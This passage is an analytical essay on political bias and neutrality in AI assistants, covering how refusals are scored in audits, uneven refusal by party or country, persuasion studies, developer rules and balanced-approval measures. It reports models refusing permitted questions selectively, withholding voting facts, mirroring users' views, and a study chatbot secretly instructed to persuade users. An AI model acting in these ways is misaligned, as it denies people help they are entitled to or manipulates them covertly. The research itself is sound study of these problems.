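DeepSeek's abortion answers show how this happens. DeepSeek took a position in about 16 of every 100 answers to strongly conservative users, and those 16 had an average score of 0.1, close to a total ban. If the 84 refusals each count as 5, the average for all 100 becomes (16 × 0.1 + 84 × 5) ÷ 100, or 4.2. For strongly liberal users, 26 answers averaging 8.2 and 74 refusals counted as 5 give an average of 5.8. The average across both groups is then 5.0.

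| System and user | Average with refusals excluded | Average with refusals scored as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, strongly liberal | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek, strongly conservative | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Grok, strongly liberal | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok, strongly conservative | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemma, either | No answers | 5.0 |

DeepSeek's positions for the two groups are about 8 points apart when refusals are excluded, but 1.6 points apart when refusals are scored as 5. Grok's answers all lean towards restriction, but scoring its refusals as 5 also puts it near the middle. This scoring makes both models look much like Gemma, which never took a position.

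The method can also exaggerate differences. On climate change, Gemma's answers stayed close to the scientific consensus, but it refused to answer sceptical users about half the time. Scoring those refusals as 5 makes it look as if Gemma's answers to sceptics had presented the science as uncertain.

There is a case for using 5, since a user who reads a balanced list of arguments may well come away with a view near the midpoint. The score then roughly describes what most users read, but it is poor evidence about whether the system treats users alike.

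Leaving refusals out creates a different problem, because few answers remain. Grok took a position in only 122 of the abortion answers it gave to users who had revealed their views, and Claude in 65. When Timoneda assumed that the missing answers would have counted against each finding as much as possible, the only one that held was GPT-5.5's tendency to move towards the user's view on abortion. A less extreme check supported the same finding for DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, but not for Claude. Auditors should therefore report how often each group got an answer as well as what the answers were.

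### Who gets refused

A system that refuses some users more than others treats them unequally, but it can be hard to tell which side benefits. On abortion, Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users and refused everyone else 97 percent of the time. This did not necessarily favour conservatives, because some of those 48 answers leaned towards legal abortion. By contrast, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservative users more often than liberal ones.

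Grok's treatment of Catalan independence more clearly favored one side. It answered strongly unionist users, who want Catalonia to stay in Spain, 56 percent of the time, and strongly pro-independence users 5 percent of the time. Its answers leaned unionist whoever was asking. They may have made unionists more confident, but they would not have converted many committed supporters of independence, who rarely got an answer.

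Whether a model refuses can also depend on the politician. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential race, found that an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused to predict how voters would rate Kamala Harris but not how they would rate Donald Trump. The paper treats such refusals as probably deliberate safeguards against misleading election predictions, but a safeguard that covers only one candidate is hard to defend as neutral.

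The best evidence that refusal can serve people in power comes from China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) estimates that Chinese-developed models are about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a political request about China than an otherwise identical request about a foreign country. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, also found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates for questions asked in Russian. Some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues counted may have occurred because the model did not recognize the person, but that is unlikely when a Chinese model is asked about a Chinese politician.

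Even if these models refused praise and criticism of the Chinese government equally often, the government would probably gain, because it has state media to make its case and its critics have few other outlets. This is a much better example of inaction favouring the stronger side than an assistant's silence on abortion in a country where both sides can advertise, publish and campaign. The Chinese case also comes closest to Bachrach and Baratz's original idea of a nondecision, because a refusal can deny people help with a grievance before they have made it public.

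### Withheld facts and what users do next

A refusal can also do harm by withholding facts. Suppose a man with an old criminal conviction asks whether he may vote, and the assistant declines to answer because the subject is political. If he is eligible but stays home, his preferred candidate loses a vote. The effect would be partisan if people who need such information mostly support the same party.

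Fisher and colleagues tested how often models avoid questions about voting and rights. They put 44 questions from official US voting websites to several models, and GPT-4o gave direct factual answers to 88.6 percent of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided 16.7 percent of 48 questions based on statements from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Both models are now old, and the questions about rights asked for opinions, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants or requests for legal facts. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* found that Microsoft's Copilot refused half the election prompts about Ireland but a quarter of those about Germany. None of these tests followed real users to see whether an unanswered question kept anyone from voting or claiming a right.

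Refusal could also favour a side through what people do afterwards. A user who gets no answer may keep the opinion they already had, which preserves the existing split. Or they may search the web, ask a friend or try a different assistant, which helps whichever side is easiest to find there. Timoneda's audit used scripts instead of people, so it could not measure any of this. An experiment could let people ask an assistant a question they choose, randomly assign them to a refusal or an answer, and record where they looked next and what they believed a month later.

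The effect of a refusal would also depend on the answer it replaced. When a scripted user had revealed no views, GPT-5.5's first answer on abortion averaged 6.8, which leans towards legality. If OpenAI made it refuse instead, supporters of legal abortion would lose some help. Grok tends to give restrictive answers, so if it refused, opponents of legal abortion would lose some help.

### How much an assistant can change minds

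If an assistant's opinions hardly influence anyone, its refusals matter little, apart from the facts they withhold. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured that influence and got very different results.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders argue for British policy positions in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

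The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited models to the length and speed of human messages, the number fell to about 12 and the models did no better than the best debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could contact again.

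These participants had agreed to a long political conversation, which is rare in everyday use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

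On a hypothetical vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that participants seldom saw the hidden arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it come up, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

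Neither experiment tested a refusal, and a user's question falls somewhere between the two situations. The user has chosen the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise it, but a short answer is much weaker than 14 minutes of argument. In a smaller test that comes closer to this case, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. A slanted answer can therefore influence people who ask for one, though probably less on subjects such as abortion, where many people have firm views.

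Few people ask AI assistants about elections or how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. In 100 million such conversations, roughly 510,000 would concern elections or voting and 10,000 would include a request for a recommendation. A slant in all of these conversations could decide a very close race, but is unlikely to change a whole country's politics quickly.

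### Limiting one company's influence

The best argument for refusing is that it limits the power of the companies that run these assistants. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million users, according to Timoneda. Rivals can read a newspaper's opinions and reply to them, but an assistant gives its opinions in private, and any political lean may recur in millions of conversations. A company that makes its assistant decline contested questions gives up much of this influence and leaves people to make up their own minds.

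Changes in Grok show why someone might want that limit. Timoneda compared conversations saved from Grok 3 in February 2026 with ones from Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's answers to the same scripted users averaged 4.4. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, so an ordinary audit might have missed the change.

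Assistants that do answer also tend to adapt to the person asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed only the politically loaded words in a question, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9 percent of the question pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2 percent. A refusal at least avoids repeating users' assumptions back to them as if they were independent advice.

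This defence only works if the company refuses everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose two campaigns want to use the same assistant to talk to voters, and it helps only one. The other has to rely on people, and in these experiments even elite debaters were less persuasive than the AI models. Selective refusal would then increase the company's influence.

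Refusing a question also doesn't make an assistant neutral if it has already taken sides. DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion. But when users last stated their views, just before the question, its replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones, so it had largely agreed with both. Even Gemma, which refused every direct question, leaned towards legal abortion in its earlier replies to strongly liberal users. Its scores rose from 6.0 to 7.0 before returning to the middle.

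Developers keep some influence even with a consistent policy, because they decide which questions count as contested. Most of the systems in the audit gave firm answers about climate change but declined to take a position on abortion. This is easy to justify because evidence can show what causes warming but cannot settle what abortion law should be. Other questions fall between these two kinds, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A company that treats this question as settled favors one side, while one that treats it as contested may withhold research that users need. Competition between assistants with different policies, which Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity, would reduce the effect of any one company's choice, as long as users knew how the policies differed.

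## AI assistants that present both sides

An assistant can describe several views without endorsing any, a technique that Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism. The user gets arguments to consider, and the company doesn't recommend one side to millions of people, but someone still has to choose which views the assistant presents.

### The developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version, which is reorganized around five values, on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in practice. In February 2025, OpenAI had summarized one of the Spec's principles as "defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore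 any topic from any perspective". The new version adds a warning, which Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

OpenAI's rules discourage refusal. In one example from an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks how scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, differ by ethnicity and parents' education. OpenAI marked a refusal as a violation and approved a reply that gave the averages and added that a complex mix of factors influences them.

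In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". If a user asks, Claude should also make the best case for "most viewpoints", well enough that people who hold them would recognize it as their own. These rules cover Anthropic's own apps, but businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface can configure it differently.

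OpenAI's default is objectivity, which Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) dismisses as too incoherent to be useful. Anthropic's default is balance among viewpoints, which requires judging when consensus is lacking. Both companies let users ask for one side only, and users who don't specify get a balanced answer.

Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as essays for the Democratic and the Republican health policy, and checking whether the replies are equally thorough and well supported. Across 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, scored 95 percent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing arguments in only 46 percent of its replies. A model therefore scores well mainly by serving two opposed users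 equally well, and it could pass without ever mentioning a view that neither party holds. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of its own that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and measures five kinds of bias.

Even-handedness is also hard to grade. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. This resembles the mistake of scoring a refusal as a moderate answer.

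Anthropic has also trained models on written character traits, a process it calls experimental and regularly revises. One trait it has used since early 2024 reads in part "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A model with this trait favours no party, but it protects one kind of status quo, the opinions its users already hold.

### The federal requirements

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House budget office put it into practice that December with a memo to agencies, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies that buy a large language model, the kind of system behind these assistants, must write two principles into the contract:

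- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Its developer may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying it. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

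Neither principle requires an assistant to present both sides. A developer could comply with a balanced answer, a refusal or an openly disclosed opinion. Enforcement is fairly light. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how the model was trained and tested, and may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

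Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition of political bias leans towards the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. A developer that treats DEI as a question with two reasonable sides might satisfy most users but still worry about satisfying a federal customer.

### Three choices before the answer

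Before an assistant can balance anything, its developer's rules and training have to settle the following:

1. **Whether the question is contested.** If it is, the user gets several views, and if not, a single answer.
2. **Which positions to include.** An answer that listed every view would be too long to read.
3. **How to frame the question.** The same policies can appear as a proposal and its opponents, or as rival options.

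The first choice depends on whose agreement counts. In 1958, when only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriages between white and Black people, an assistant that followed public consensus might have described such marriages as simply wrong. That would have helped keep people from seeing the legality of Virginia's ban as an open question.

The second choice determines what looks moderate. Suppose an assistant presents two positions on the federal minimum wage and a user with no firm view settles halfway between them.

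| Positions presented | Halfway point |
|---|---|
| No minimum, or $7.25 | About $3.63 |
| $7.25, or $15 | About $11.13 |
| $15, or $25 | $20 |

Even if each answer gave its two positions equal space and equally good arguments, the user's conclusion would differ by more than $16 an hour because of a choice the user never saw.

Presenting both sides is closer to setting an agenda than refusing to answer is. When an assistant refuses, the user knows they have to find the options elsewhere. A balanced answer supplies options and looks complete, so the user has little reason to search for a missing one. If the same rules shape millions of answers, they work as a mobilization of bias, favouring the positions those answers usually include.

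The comparison with a legislature has limits. A committee chair can stop a bill that most members want, but a user can ask the assistant what other views exist or request the case for one of them. This protects people who already suspect something is missing but does little for those who have never heard of the alternative.

### One question in two framings

A question about the federal minimum wage can also be framed in different ways. A user might ask "Should Congress raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15?" or, without indicating which figure is the law, "Would a federal minimum wage of $7.25 or $15 be better?"

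| | Whether to raise it | Which level is better |
|---|---|---|
| Case for $15 | Must show that the gains justify a change | Must show that $15 works better |
| Case for $7.25 | Can rest on doubts about the increase | Must show that $7.25 works better |
| Cost of switching | Counts against $15 | Easily drops out |
| People who want $12 | Answer "no", along with people who want no minimum at all | Have no answer that fits |

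In the first framing, an assistant can write one paragraph for each side and still give the existing law an advantage. Opponents of the increase can say that it might eliminate jobs or hurt small firms. Only in the second framing do they also have to explain why $7.25 is the right figure and why inflation should keep eroding it.

But the second framing leaves out that employers have set prices and hired people under the existing law. Suddenly doubling the minimum wage would impose costs on them that a long-established $15 minimum would not. An assistant that hides which policy is in force removes the status quo's unearned advantage, but it also removes this legitimate argument for keeping the current law.

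A better answer would state the current law as a fact, treat the cost of switching separately, and compare several wage levels using the same questions. A developer could check for any remaining bias toward the current law by reversing the facts. Suppose the minimum were already $15 and someone proposed cutting it to $7.25. If the assistant's paragraph in favour of $7.25 would then look weak, leaving aside the cost of switching, much of its force came from $7.25 being the current law.

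Users usually choose the framing, and an assistant that rewrites their questions may seem evasive. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. But a user who asks whether to raise the minimum wage has made no false assumption, so a rule about premises would not correct a tilt in the framing.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

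Instead of judging an answer's wording, researchers can ask people on each side what they think of it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, proposed this standard in February 2025 under the name "maximum equal approval", and likened it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. In May 2026, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested it on a large scale. Their definition works like this:

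1. People on each side of an issue rate how far they approve of an answer, from 0 to 1. Each side's average is its approval score.
2. The researchers discard an answer if another one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
3. Among those, the most neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between the two scores.

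The second step matters because an answer that everyone dislikes equally has no gap at all.

The study covered 20 American issues on which values divide people, including abortion, gun control, deportation, school vouchers and the minimum wage. The researchers collected ordinary answers from five AI models to 200 questions, which ranged from neutral to strongly slanted and nearly all came from real Reddit posts. They also had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

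| Type of answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

These are averages over all 20 issues. Grok's ordinary answers have as small a gap as the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced ones better, so the second step would discard Grok's. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues. The ordinary answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives, although the lean varied by issue.

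On average, people's approval was less than 10 percent lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side, and their fairness ratings hardly differed. Abortion was an exception, with conservatives' approval falling by 26 percent. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One opponent of school vouchers complained that "There are not two sides of this coin".

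Stray and colleagues also expect that the stronger the case an answer makes for one side, the less fair the other side will rate it. They base this on the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. The experiment did not vary the strength of the arguments, so this remains a prediction.

An assistant trained to maximize equal approval may learn to leave out strong arguments. Suppose a balanced answer on a carbon tax scores 0.68 with supporters and 0.69 with opponents. The developer adds a true and powerful argument for the tax, and the scores become 0.70 and 0.64. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.06, so training for equal approval would favor the weaker answer. Stray and colleagues hope people will mark an answer down for weak arguments on their own side as well as for misleading ones on the other. That would limit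 the problem, but only if people notice when an argument for their side is missing.

### What approval scores miss

An answer can score highly with both sides even if the study left out other positions. The study asked participants whether they supported or opposed a $15 minimum wage. In the August 2026 YouGov poll, support for $12 was five points higher than for $15, so at least 5 percent of Americans supported $12 but not $15. The study would have grouped these people with the opponents, and an answer could have won approval from both groups without mentioning $12.

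The wording of the issues also influenced which side people ended up on. About half of the 20 questions ask about a change to existing policy, such as ending birthright citizenship or increasing taxes on the wealthy. For student debt, the researchers originally asked about cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but the positions they list for participants mention no amount. Someone could easily favour cancelling $10,000 and oppose cancelling an unspecified amount.

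Stray and colleagues recognize that it is hard to decide which sides to include. They suggest a statistical method that groups people by opinion. If an answer has room for *k* positions, the method guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. An answer with two positions therefore guarantees a place only to a group with at least half the population. To be guaranteed a place, the 4 percent who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have needed an answer with 25 positions.

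The method could still include smaller groups, and it is less arbitrary than letting a company's staff choose. But it counts only people who already hold a view, so it cannot find a demand that people never formed because nobody suggested it to them, which was Lukes's worry. A developer would need another source of positions, such as other countries' laws or specialists' proposals.

Stray and colleagues also answer a criticism they take from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating unequal sides equally just reproduces the status quo. They reply that equal approval helps small groups, that favouring the weaker side would drive others to different sources, and that people often dispute which side is weaker.

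Arithmetic supports the first reply. In the earlier example, 60 users favour a new tax and 40 oppose it, and a refusal would probably leave that split unchanged. If a balanced answer persuades a tenth of each group to switch, the tax loses six supporters and gains four, so the split becomes 58 to 42. Presenting both sides equally, though neutral in intent, therefore helps the less popular side in this case.

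The less popular side is not always the less powerful one, however. Opponents of higher taxes on the wealthy may be a rich minority, and U.S. Steel was a single company in a city whose residents breathed its smoke. Equal space would have helped the outnumbered side in either dispute. The third reply is more persuasive, because a company that tried to favour the weak would first have to decide who they were, and could use that decision to favour its friends.

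### Where the evidence is one-sided

An answer that gives equal space to two positions suggests that they have similar support, which is misleading when nearly all the evidence is on one side. Someone who asks whether the climate is warming and reads one paragraph for and one against gets a false impression of the evidence, even if every sentence is accurate.

The usual reply is to separate facts from values. Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" and exclude ones like "is climate change occurring?" Anthropic likewise asks Claude to be factually accurate on every topic. On a carbon tax, an assistant could state plainly that emissions warm the planet, estimate what the tax would do to fuel prices, and then present different views on who should bear the cost.

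This works well for many questions and is a better policy than balancing everything. An assistant that tried to avoid influencing anyone would do worse because, as Stray and colleagues observe, it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

Facts cannot always be separated from values. People who disagree about a policy often disagree about which sources to trust, and whom they trust can reflect their values. A parent who distrusts a government agency will not accept its figures as neutral. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes of fact are really disputes over sources and interpretation.

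An assistant can also favour a side by choosing which facts to give. One assistant might answer a question about the death penalty with the number of prisoners whom courts later found innocent, while another might give the number of people murdered by released killers. Both figures could be correct, but they would leave a reader with different impressions. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* made a similar complaint about the Model Spec, calling it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy.

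Some words both describe and judge. "Hate speech" is the study's name for one of its issues, and a person who thinks the speech in question is legitimate may reject the label before reading either argument. Anthropic's preference for neutral terms helps where a neutral term exists. "Speech that attacks people for their race or religion" is more precise, but someone must still judge what counts as an attack.

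Developers don't treat every question of value as open. All six systems in Timoneda's audit condemned Nazism, and few people would want them to present both sides. Anthropic's phrase "empirical or moral consensus" allows for this, since moral questions can also be settled. But developers cannot use evidence to determine whether a moral consensus is sound, and most people were wrong about interracial marriage in 1958. Developers can reduce the harm from a mistaken consensus by having the assistant report that a view is unpopular and still explain it properly to anyone who asks.
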